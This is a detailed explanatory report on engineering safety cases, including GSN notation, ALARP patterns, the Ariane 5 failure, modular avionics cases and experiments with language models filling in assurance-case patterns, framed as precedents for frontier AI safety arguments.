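# Safety elements out of context and reusable safety case patterns as precedents for AI safety argument templates

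## What a safety case is, and why anyone would write one early

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and self-driving cars, usually to persuade a regulator or a customer to let the system into service. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. Nobody knows quite what such a model can do until its developer has trained it, and by then there may be little time left to argue about its safety. Engineers in older industries have faced versions of this problem for about thirty years, and they have several ways of preparing a safety argument before they have all the facts.

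The practice developed in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces its roots to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) connects its later spread to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Both industries already had safety standards, but designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Until then, regulators had mostly set detailed rules, such as construction codes, and an operator who followed them could call the plant safe. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that the plant is safe, and the regulator judges that argument.

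Researchers do not yet know whether this works better than following rules. Habli and colleagues found very little systematic research on it. What they found was mostly literature reviews, interviews in which practitioners report on their own work, and accounts of single projects. They do not conclude that safety cases fail. The value of most other safety activities is also unsettled, because their effects are hard to measure.

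### The parts of a safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. No plant or aircraft is free of risk, so a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is low enough by some agreed measure. This is why the definition includes the word "acceptably".

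A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the British consultancy that developed the CAE format, gives the example "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as test results, analyses or inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and engineers often neglect it. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes reports with hundreds of pages of failure analysis that barely explain how the analysis bears on safety, leaving the reader to guess.

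Context is the set of conditions under which the author means a claim to hold. A safety claim cannot be argued without it because, as Kelly points out, nobody could show that even a house brick is safe in every possible use. For the same reason, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises stating in the top claim how the system will be operated, instead of writing only that the system is acceptably safe. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true and deliberately does not support.

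### One argument in two notations

Some engineers write all this in ordinary prose, but many prefer a diagram. Researchers at the University of York created the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Adelard's claims-arguments-evidence format serves the same purpose with fewer kinds of element.

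Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a NASA working paper, uses a small control system as an example. Reduced to two of its hazards, one catastrophic and one major, and with an assumption added from a similar example in the SCSC standard, the argument looks like this:

| Content | GSN element and shape | Nearest part in claims, arguments and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The control system is acceptably safe | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
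| The definition of "acceptably safe", the list of hazards and the tolerable rate for each | Context (box with rounded ends) | Wording of the claim |
| Deal with each identified hazard in turn | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The analysts have identified all credible hazards | Assumption (oval marked A) | Stated with the argument |
| The catastrophic hazard has a probability below one in a million per year | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
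| The major hazard has a probability below one in a thousand per year | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| These are the permitted limits for hazards of each kind | Justification (oval marked J) | Argument |
| A fault tree analysis for each hazard | Solution (circle) | Evidence |

A fault tree analysis works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, which makes it possible to estimate the failure's probability. In the GSN diagram, lines with solid arrowheads run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the author has not yet developed, so a team can draw an argument before it has the evidence.

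A GSN diagram sets out an argument but doesn't prove it, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. Holloway notes that safety arguments are rarely deductive, so even a good one establishes its conclusion only to some level of confidence. In this example, a sceptical reader might question the assumption first, because if the analysts missed a hazard, both fault trees could be correct and the system still dangerous. Under the SCSC rules, an assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so one false assumption near the top can undermine much of the sound work below.

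### Integrity levels

Holloway's full example has a second branch, on software. Engineers developed the control system's primary protection system to integrity level 4 and its secondary one to level 2. An integrity level is a grade of how carefully engineers must design, check and test to meet a safety requirement, and a higher level means more work.

Carmakers use the grades in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, first published in 2011. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers grade a hazard by rating its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure, how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would matter, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability, how well the people involved could avoid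 the harm, runs from C1, simple to control, to C3, difficult or impossible. Engineers then look up the grade in a table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is graded "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. In one scenario, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the driver has stopped paying attention, and the system steers too little, so the car leaves the road and hits something solid. They rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the driver could easily have corrected the drift (C1), the same severity and exposure would have given ASIL B.

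The grade therefore depends on what the engineers assume about everything around the part. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves unintentionally. Engineers analysing the brakes may grade this hazard lower than engineers analysing the steering, because the brake engineers assume the driver can still steer to correct the swerve. A supplier who does not know which car a part will go into has to guess whether such assumptions will hold.

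### Why start before the system is finished

Engineers used to write the safety case after design and analysis, and Kelly lists the problems this caused. Some teams discovered only at the end that they could not make a satisfactory argument, and had to redesign or even discard a finished product. Others had to defend the existing design, and relied on probability estimates where a design feature would have been more convincing. Teams also forgot why they had made particular safety decisions. Few companies publicise such failures, but Kelly retells one from the Alpha Reduction Plant at the Sellafield nuclear site. The safety department saw the plans only once they were a firm proposal, and found hazards that ruled out a convincing case. An expensive redesign ran into other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which treated the safety case as one of the design requirements, produced an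 acceptable plant.

British defence standards came to require the safety case in stages. A preliminary case follows the definition of the system's requirements, an interim one follows the initial design, and an operational one comes just before service. A team writing the preliminary case has no detailed design and nothing to test, but it can set out the scope, the main hazards, the planned line of argument and the kinds of evidence it expects to collect. It can also ask the customer or regulator whether that kind of argument would be acceptable. Kelly sketches a preliminary case for a new car braking system with three lines of argument: the team will deal with the hazards, comply with the relevant standards and improve on existing brakes. The sketch contains no evidence, but it shows what the team must establish, including what counts as normal operation and which existing brakes will serve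 as the baseline.

### Four ways to prepare an argument in advance

A preliminary safety case is still written for one project, by people who know roughly what they are building. Engineers who want to start earlier, or to reuse the same argument many times, have to leave something open, and their methods differ mainly in what they leave open.

A safety case pattern is a safety argument with blanks that a later team fills in with the facts of its own system. For the control system above, a pattern would set out the hazard branch, leaving the particular hazards and limits blank, and would include notes on when the reasoning applies.

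A safety case module contains the safety argument for one part of a system. The team in charge of the primary protection system, for example, writes the argument for that system, declares which claims other teams may rely on, and marks any claim that needs support from elsewhere. When engineers put the whole case together, they record in a safety case contract which claim supports which, and in what shared context.

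A supplier who wants to sell one protection unit to many carmakers has no particular vehicle to analyse, so it assumes a set of safety requirements, an ASIL and some operating conditions, and builds to those. The buyer must then check that the assumptions hold in the actual car. The ISO 26262 term for such a product is a safety element out of context (SEooC).

An argument template fixes the outline of a whole safety case: the top claim, the main branches and the kinds of evidence each branch will need. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a template as a complete blueprint and a pattern as a fragment that can be combined with others. AI researchers generally use "template" in this broad sense. The SCSC standard uses "template argument" more narrowly, for a fully worked piece of argument that is repeated for each entry in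 a set of data, such as a list of requirements and their tests.

These methods overlap, and a template may well contain several patterns, but each method exposes its users to a different mistake. A team can fill in a pattern that does not suit its system, or join two modules whose contexts conflict. A buyer can fail to check a supplier's assumptions. A template may have no branch for a hazard its author never thought of.

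### Why AI developers want arguments ready

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Their developers train a large neural network on a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than specifying each ability in advance as a brake engineer would. Lee and colleagues describe the capabilities as "discovered after training".

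Developers do get some earlier indications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that it typically repeats its evaluations when a model "nears or completes training". It scores that developer at zero for evaluation frequency because the developer commits to no fixed interval of time or computing power. The end of training does not settle what a model can do either, because further training, new tools or different prompts can change its behaviour.

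Some companies grade models by capability and tie safeguards to the grade, as with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues see these as a possible counterpart to integrity levels, though integrity levels usually rest on an industry standard, while AI companies set their own levels under voluntary commitments.

Frequent releases also make safety cases harder to write. Engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI developers release new models several times a year and keep modifying them afterwards. A team that started each safety case from scratch would have to devise the argument, collect the evidence and have both reviewed between the last tests and the launch. If the argument is already prepared, reviewers can criticise the reasoning before there is a launch date to defend, and the developer learns early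 which tests it will need. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts flexibility among the main benefits of safety cases in such a fast-changing field. It also warns that these models' opaque workings and open-ended uses make it particularly hard to predict whether and how they will cause harm, a prediction that anyone writing an early argument has to attempt.

Kelly's reason for starting early, to influence the design, is also stronger than saving time. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. Developers argue that a model is safe because their tests found nothing bad, while an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. A template that only speeds up the final paperwork would not address that criticism.

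The older methods also rely on knowledge that AI developers lack. A supplier who builds a part out of context knows the part but not the car it will go into. A developer who drafts a safety argument before training may know a fair amount about the intended users and planned safeguards, but much less about the model. The question is how well methods designed for unknown surroundings can work for a system whose abilities are unknown, and how much of its safety argument anyone can responsibly fix before the tests are done.

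## 1996 to 2013: from copied safety arguments to documented patterns

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused from the Ariane 4 rocket, where it had worked well. They had also kept a judgement, correct for Ariane 4, that one of the software's calculations needed no protection against very large numbers. Nobody found out before the launch that this was false for Ariane 5.

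### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

Before launch, the system has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This calculation, called alignment, gives meaningful results only before liftoff. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the system switched to flight mode, which happened nine seconds before the end of the countdown. This let launch controllers restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature because its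 launch sequence is different, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The function therefore kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

One of those results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value well below that limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition the number became too large for the format. The backup system registered an error and shut down, as its specification required, and the active system did the same a twentieth of a second later. The active system then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they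 would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

Engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed that these three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. But the source code did not include the reason for it, and the Inquiry Board concluded that the volume of documents had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

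Later checks also missed the problem, largely because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but never against the new flight path. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real inertial systems in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the systems were already considered fully qualified. The board accepted that the project's reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The backup system did not help because it ran the same software, and the designers had included it to protect against random hardware faults.

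After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory data and reproduced the failure. The board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values of quantities, and check each one against the restrictions on using the equipment. It wanted trajectory data included in the specifications and tests, and the justification documents given the same attention as the code. It also asked for outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done.

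### Copying between safety cases

The board addressed reused software and did not discuss safety cases, but safety engineers were reusing arguments in much the same way. A team would paste the text of an earlier project's safety case into the new one and adjust it. Kelly and McDermid (1997) proposed a more systematic method in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*.

*Safety Case Patterns*, a paper Kelly and McDermid published the following year, lists six problems with cutting and pasting. Engineers can easily overlook a useful old argument. Reuse happens by chance, so a project manager cannot plan on it. The new system's context may differ from the old one's, which can undermine a critical assumption. Nobody tracks where the copies go, so a faulty argument can spread from project to project. Teams argue the same point in slightly different ways for no good reason, which makes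 it harder to claim that the company has a mature process. Finally, the company has no place to record what its engineers have learned about making a good safety case, so it loses that knowledge.

The change of context is the problem most like flight 501. Copied text is especially prone to it because the original author usually had no reason to write down conditions that everyone on that project took for granted.

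Kelly and McDermid's remedy was to document convincing safety arguments as patterns, an approach they borrowed from software design, which had taken it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to record what makes buildings work. For example, a courtyard feels alive if people have a reason to walk through it and those sitting in it have something to look at. Software designers then added a standard form for documenting each pattern.

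### Pattern symbols and the written record

A safety case pattern starts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with a few extra symbols. A small triangle under an element marks a blank to fill in, and the author writes the blank in curly brackets, as in "{System X} is safe". A hollow diamond marks a claim that needs further support, as it does in ordinary diagrams, and an element can carry both the triangle and the diamond. A solid diamond where a line divides means that the team chooses between lines of argument. A solid ball on a line means that the team must repeat the part below it, for instance once per hazard, and a hollow ball means that the element below is optional.

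In one of Kelly and McDermid's examples, the top claim is that {System X} is safe, and the team supports it by arguing that each safety-related function is safe. A ball on the line means that the claim "{Function Y} is safe" has to appear once for each function. These claims would not be enough if two functions that are harmless alone could be dangerous in combination. The team therefore also has to argue either that the functions are independent or that their interactions are not hazardous, a choice marked by a solid diamond.

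Patterns vary in scope. Some set out the upper levels of a whole argument, while others cover only what an engineer may conclude from one type of evidence. A pattern for arguing that software meets its integrity level could work in many industries, but one for showing compliance with a particular regulator's principles would probably work only in that regulator's industry.

Besides the diagram, Kelly and McDermid require a written description of each pattern under 13 headings taken from software design. It explains what the pattern is for, what each element does, how to fill it in and which claims will still need support afterwards. The pattern's author describes the necessary context under "applicability". Kelly and McDermid think it matters even more for safety to make clear where a pattern should not be applied, because otherwise people will unknowingly use it on projects it does not suit.

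Their own published example, a pattern for the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, only partly meets this standard. According to its description, the pattern suits settings where people accept that principle. The description also lists three pitfalls, but it includes no setting where the pattern would be wrong, and the entry for examples reads "TBD".

### Filling in the ALARP pattern

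Under the ALARP principle, engineers divide risks into three bands. They may not leave an intolerable risk in the system. They may leave a tolerable risk once they have reduced it so far that reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. A negligible risk needs no further work if they can show that it is negligible.

Suppose a company is building a driverless cart to move goods around a warehouse. Its hazard log, a running record of hazards, has three entries, each with a risk category from A (the worst) to D. The pattern begins with five items of context: the list of hazards, a definition for each of three risk bands (intolerable, tolerable and negligible), and a definition of disproportionate cost. The company defines intolerable risk as category A, tolerable risk as B or C, and negligible risk as D. It calls a safety measure disproportionate if it would cost more than ten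 times the value of the harm it prevents.

| Hazard | Original category | Claims the company must now support |
|---|---|---|
| The cart hits a person at full speed | A (intolerable) | The risk is now tolerable; the cart has to share the aisles with people to be useful; the company has fitted a speed limiter and an obstacle scanner; any further reduction would be disproportionately expensive |
| The battery catches fire while charging | C (tolerable) | The cart needs a battery to do its job; the company has fitted a temperature cut-off; any further reduction would be disproportionately expensive |
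| The cart brushes against someone while parking at low speed | D (negligible) | An analysis of likelihood and harm shows that the risk is negligible |

The top claim is that the company has addressed the system's hazards in accordance with the ALARP principle. Three claims support it, one for each risk band. Under the pattern, the company could support the claim that no intolerable risks are present by citing the hazard log if it had never found such a risk. Because it has found one, it must argue that it has eliminated the hazard or reduced the risk to a tolerable or negligible level. A cart too slow to hurt anyone would be too slow to be useful, so the company reduces the risk to a tolerable level. The collision risk then needs the same three supporting claims as any other tolerable risk.

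The filled-in pattern gives the company eight claims to support but no evidence for any of them. The company must now show, for instance, what a better scanner would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

The pitfalls in the written description mostly concern the definitions. If the company had defined only category B as tolerable, the battery fire would have fallen between two bands, and the diagram would have looked complete without any claim about it. The definitions may also be hard to apply to the company's hazard log as written. If the engineers do not agree on when to stop reducing a risk, they may put far more effort into one hazard than into another of the same size.

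The five items of context also omit where the cart will run. If the company later sold it to supermarkets, where children might run out in front of it, an engineer could replace "warehouse cart" with "supermarket cart" throughout and the argument would still fit the pattern. The engineer would have to notice without the pattern's help that the hazard list was out of date. This is close to what happened with Ariane 5, and a pattern prevents it only if its author thought to include the condition that later changes.

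Kelly and McDermid aimed to define reusable parts and themes of safety cases, not whole cases. They wanted engineers to adapt these patterns to their own situation, with guidance instead of hard rules. Others later wrote templates for entire cases, and met objections that the patterns had largely avoided.

### The York software catalogue

Kelly's own catalogue of patterns, in his 1998 doctoral thesis, was a cross-section of useful arguments for unconnected parts of a safety case. None of them dealt specifically with software. In 2003 Rob Weaver, also at York, produced a catalogue of connected patterns for software. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, found Weaver's catalogue too narrow, because it concentrated on failures the designers already knew about, and too rigid to accommodate new technology. They replaced it with five linked patterns, most of them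 written in 2008 and 2009.

The catalogue is based on the idea that every software safety argument has to establish the same basic claims, and only the support for those claims differs between systems. Software cannot hurt anyone by itself, so the argument begins with the hazards of the whole system and identifies how the software could contribute to each. It then follows the software through successive levels of design, which the catalogue calls tiers, from the requirements through the architecture and detailed design to the code.

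At each tier of the design, the team has to argue that the software meets its safety requirements, that those requirements suit the tier and can be traced back to the tier above, that the designers have not introduced any dangerous errors there, and that they have worked out what could go wrong at that tier and dealt with it. The same pattern applies at every tier, however many a project has.

The catalogue's top-level pattern has context boxes describing where the system will operate, the software, and the system around it. It also states the assumption that someone has correctly identified all the hazards of the whole system. The software team cannot check this for itself, and the pattern requires another part of the safety case to support it. A team may also state as an assumption, rather than argue, that it has carried the requirements down correctly from one tier to the next, though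 Hawkins and Kelly warn that this makes the argument significantly weaker.

The catalogue defines the limits of its patterns less carefully. Its entry for the top-level pattern recommends using it whenever a safety case needs an argument about software, and lists no cases where it should not be used.

### Two case studies

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* describes how Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried the patterns on two real systems in about 2011. They set four criteria. The patterns should be easy for software teams to understand and apply, and they should suit any safety-critical software. The resulting argument should concentrate on how the software contributes to hazards, and a reviewer should be able to judge easily whether the argument is good enough.

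The first system was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless off-road vehicle from BAE Systems. It navigated by GPS and, if it lost the signal, estimated its position from its own motion sensors. The estimate grew steadily worse, so in a long tunnel, for example, the vehicle could eventually hit an obstacle it had planned to avoid. The researchers developed the argument for this one hazard down to the point where a full safety case would present evidence. They had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases.

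The researchers ran into trouble at the start because the pattern called for a statement of how the software could contribute to the hazard, and the project did not have one. The project required the vehicle to keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned, but this requirement does not mention a hazard and could apply to hardware as much as to software. The researchers rewrote it as a failure in which the software does not plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked. They could then divide this into more specific requirements, including one that the vehicle must stop if it has no signal for more than 30 seconds. Stopping created another risk, since a military vehicle that stops in a tunnel may fall into enemy hands.

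The second system was safety-critical aircraft software at a fairly early stage of development. One component ran the system. Another, called the safety monitor, checked every critical command and blocked any that would break a formally specified set of safety rules. Tests of the complete software checked these rules directly, but unit tests checked only that the code matched its design, and nobody had shown that the design captured the rules. A unit could therefore pass its tests and still break a rule. Applying the patterns exposed this gap because they require direct evidence at every tier. It also showed that the team had looked for new kinds of failure only at the architecture level, and not very systematically.

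Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the patterns met all four criteria. The evidence is strongest for the third. The aircraft software developers said that much of their effort went into general quality work instead of addressing specific contributions to hazards, which is useful to learn early in a project. The evidence that the patterns are easy to use is weaker, since it comes mainly from the vehicle study, where the researchers were confused at first. Hawkins and colleagues ask for clearer guidance on filling in the patterns, especially for large systems.

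A more basic limitation of the study is that the catalogue's own developers chose the criteria and judged the results, and no second team worked on the same systems without the patterns. An experienced safety engineer might have found the same gaps anyway. Still, the two cases show that patterns can reveal real weaknesses before a system is finished, including in a prototype whose design was still changing.

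### Making patterns exact enough for a computer

In *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (2013), Denney and Pai addressed the step for which the York researchers wanted better guidance. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had built safety cases for an unmanned aircraft. Existing software tools could copy a pattern's diagram, but an engineer still had to fill in each blank by hand. The notation was also so imprecise that two engineers could read the same pattern differently. Denney and Pai aimed to define patterns precisely enough for a program to fill them in from a table of data.

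In the fuller version, Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, write a pattern as

P = ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩

N is the set of elements in the diagram, and l gives each one's type, text and status. The function p gives the name of an element's blank and the type of value that may go in it, such as a requirement or a test method. The arrow stands for the links between elements. For each link, m gives the smallest and largest number of copies allowed, so an optional element has a range of 0 to 1. Where there is a choice, c gives the smallest and largest number of alternatives the team may take. An ordinary safety argument is a pattern with no blanks in which every range is exactly 1.

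Some patterns that look reasonable on paper do not make sense under this definition, so Denney and Pai add conditions:

- A repeated element must contain a blank or lead to one, with no other repetition of fixed text in between. Otherwise the program would have no data from which to decide how many copies to make.
- A pattern may loop back on itself, as the York pattern does from tier to tier, but every loop must have a way out.
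- No element in the finished argument may hang from two parents.

An engineer can turn a pattern into an argument by filling blanks, settling choices, making the required copies and unrolling loops. Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all arguments that these four steps can produce. The order of the steps matters. If an engineer settles a choice inside a loop before unrolling the loop, each repetition must use the same answer.

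Their program works from a table with a column for each blank. Take a simple pattern with three levels: a system is safe because its hazards are under control, and each hazard is under control because certain measures work. For the warehouse cart, the table might contain a single row:

| {System} | {Hazard} | {Measure} |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Collision, battery fire | (speed limiter, scanner), (temperature cut-off, smoke alarm, fireproof bay) |

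The brackets keep each group of measures with its hazard. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts the first row at the top of the pattern. Any later row carries a label, such as "{Hazard}: battery fire", naming the existing element to which the new branch belongs.
2. It goes through the columns in order, from the top of the pattern down.
3. For each value, it copies any fixed text between the last filled element and the new one. It repeats this text only where the text comes after a repetition symbol.
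4. It finds the right parent. For the first value in a row this is the row's starting point, and for later values it is the element with the matching position in the brackets.
5. It creates the new element with the value in its blank, attaches it and records its position.
6. It moves on to the next column and, after the last column, to the next row.

The resulting argument for the cart has one claim at the top and two below it, one about the collision and one about the battery fire. The collision claim has two claims under it, and the battery fire claim has three.

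Denney and Pai sketch a proof that the program works correctly if the pattern meets their conditions and the table fits the pattern. In 2013 they had stated, without proof, that it always produces a proper instance of the pattern. They narrowed this claim in 2015 to say that the program is certain to produce a complete argument only if the table is complete, and otherwise produces a correct fragment.

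If the table has no value for a blank, the program leaves that element out of the argument, so a reader sees no gap. Denney and Pai mention that the program could instead keep the element and mark it as unfilled, which seems much safer for a document meant to persuade someone that nothing is missing.

The proof also covers only the form of the argument. The program can reject a value of the wrong type, but it will accept a false statement of the right type. Someone filling in a pattern for the Ariane 5 navigation software could have entered Ariane 4's velocity limit and obtained a well-formed argument. Denney and Pai expect the main benefit to be that engineers and regulators can spend their time choosing suitable patterns and criticising a short general argument instead of checking a long specific one line by line. They did not measure the time saved.

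By 2015, researchers could list about 40 patterns from earlier work, and they added six of their own. Kelly had left several of his patterns unpublished because the material was classified.

### Language models as pattern fillers

A program of this kind needs a tidy table, which few projects have. The facts are usually scattered across design documents, test reports and emails, so large language models are an obvious tool to try. Odu, Belle and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). ("Assurance case" is the broader term for arguments of this kind, including those about security.) They collected published patterns and the arguments experts had made from them. They then rewrote each pattern as a list of logical statements, asked the models to fill it in and compared the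 results with the experts' versions.

The researchers tried eight combinations of supporting material, running each combination five times per model on each of four systems, for 320 arguments in all. The best combination included the pattern, one worked example from another system and technical information about the system itself. These are GPT-4o's median scores with that combination. For similarity, a score of 1 would mean identical wording or meaning. The two raters, both members of the research team, gave marks from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

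| System | Blanks in the pattern | Match in wording | Match in meaning | Raters' average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 10 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Underwater vehicle | 8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 3.2 and 2.4 |
| Infusion pump | 21 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 3.8 and 3.2 |
| Instant messaging server | 9 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 3.0 and 2.4 |

Without a pattern or other help, neither model scored above 0.05 for wording or 0.23 for meaning. Patterns clearly helped the models produce something like an expert's argument. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 3.05 across both raters and all four systems. Both averages are close to "moderately reasonable". Odu and colleagues recommend using models for first drafts and leaving the rest to human experts.

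The wording scores need careful interpretation because much of an expert's argument is fixed text from the pattern. When the researchers removed the technical information and changed nothing else, GPT-4o's wording score for the drone system rose from 0.77 to 0.83. A model can evidently match an expert's wording quite closely with little information about the system. The score for meaning was more sensitive to the change, falling from 0.73 to 0.37 for the infusion pump.

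The most instructive errors involved repetition, for which Denney and Pai had also needed special rules. The underwater vehicle's argument combined the ALARP pattern with another pattern, and one label allowed "one or more" copies of a claim. The experts' version had 24 elements. In one comparison, GPT-4 Turbo produced 18 elements and made one copy where the experts made three. GPT-4o made all three copies but produced 42 elements, partly because it developed two branches that the experts had left undeveloped. Developing those branches could help in a draft, but it could also hide a gap that the experts had deliberately left visible.

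Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores don't show the limit of what models can do. The scores may also overstate the two models' ability, since the published arguments could have been in their training data. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) provides a public collection of human-written and machine-written arguments, which researchers can use to study how the two differ and whether a classifier can tell them apart.

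Others have generated arguments without patterns. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a legal requirement from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a short description of a wildfire monitoring system. The model searched the manufacturer's documents repeatedly until it rated the material sufficient, then wrote an argument. It produced 70 arguments covering seven requirements, and 307 of their 356 items of evidence (86%) cited a source in the manufacturer's files.

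That figure measures whether a citation exists. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that it does not show whether the evidence is correct. They also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an independent auditor's records, but the test contained at most 30 pairs of statements. They regard the 49 items without a citation as a useful sign of gaps in the manufacturer's documents. An item could also lack a citation because the search missed an existing document, so someone still has to check.

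## 2001 to 2012: modular safety cases in avionics

A team can fill in a safety case pattern once it has settled on a design, but by 2001 aircraft makers were turning to computers whose configuration might never be final. In older aircraft, each system, such as navigation or engine control, ran on its own hardware, so engineers could analyse and justify it separately. In integrated modular avionics, a single computing system runs the programs for many functions. Its operator can add a program or switch to another manufacturer's hardware, and the system may move a program to a different processor after a fault.

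### Too many arrangements to argue for

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, explained why reconfigurable avionics computers were a problem for safety cases. Regulators were used to accepting one safety case for one fixed system. A manufacturer could try to argue in advance for every arrangement of programs the computer allows, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly. Ten programs that can each run on any of four processors can be arranged in more than a million ways. Kelly judged this approach too expensive for all but the smallest systems. The manufacturer could instead argue for a single arrangement, but would then need a new safety case for every later change and lose the flexibility that was the reason for buying the computer.

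Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that follow the divisions of the computer as closely as possible. Some modules would cover individual programs, and others would cover the shared platform with arguments that hold whatever programs run on it. One of the platform modules would argue that a set of rules for combining programs is safe. The manufacturer would then justify a particular arrangement by showing that it follows the rules and that each program in it is safe, instead of starting again. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* also describes writing "blueprints" in advance, each covering a class of permitted arrangements.

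Railway engineers were already reusing safety cases in a similar way. Kelly points out that a European railway standard distinguished between safety cases for a generic product, a generic application of it and a specific application. Engineers renewing the signals on a line could cite an existing case for using a particular points machine at one type of junction, and that case could cite another for the machine itself.

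### What each module has to declare

Engineers who want to use a module need to know what it relies on without studying the whole argument. Kelly therefore requires the author of every module to declare seven things. He gives the example of a top-level module for a system with three safety-related functions:

| What the author declares | Entry in Kelly's example |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims the module supports | The system is acceptably safe |
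| 2. Evidence it presents | None |
| 3. Context it defines | The list of the system's safety-related functions |
| 4. Claims that still need support from another module | Function C is acceptably safe |
| 5. Claims it relies on in a named module | Functions A and B are acceptably safe; all the functions are independent |
| 6. Evidence it relies on in a named module | None |
| 7. Context it relies on in a named module | None |

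The claim about function C is open, because nobody has yet decided which module will support it. The module's claims under item 1 are fully supported only once engineers have dealt with everything under items 4 to 7. Researchers later wrote similar pairs of assumptions and guarantees for components themselves.

Software engineers usually hide the inner workings of a component from its users. Kelly lets safety case authors keep some claims private, but requires them to declare all context and evidence, however deep in the argument they appear. He cites the Ariane 5 accident as an example of the danger of hidden assumptions.

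### Joining two modules

Engineers join two modules in three steps:

1. They look for claims that need support in one module and match claims that the other supports. A partial match is acceptable, since several modules may share the work. Each module may also support the other, as long as the reasoning does not go in a circle.
2. They check that the context and evidence in the two modules are consistent.
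3. They follow every cross-reference from one module to the other and confirm that the item exists.

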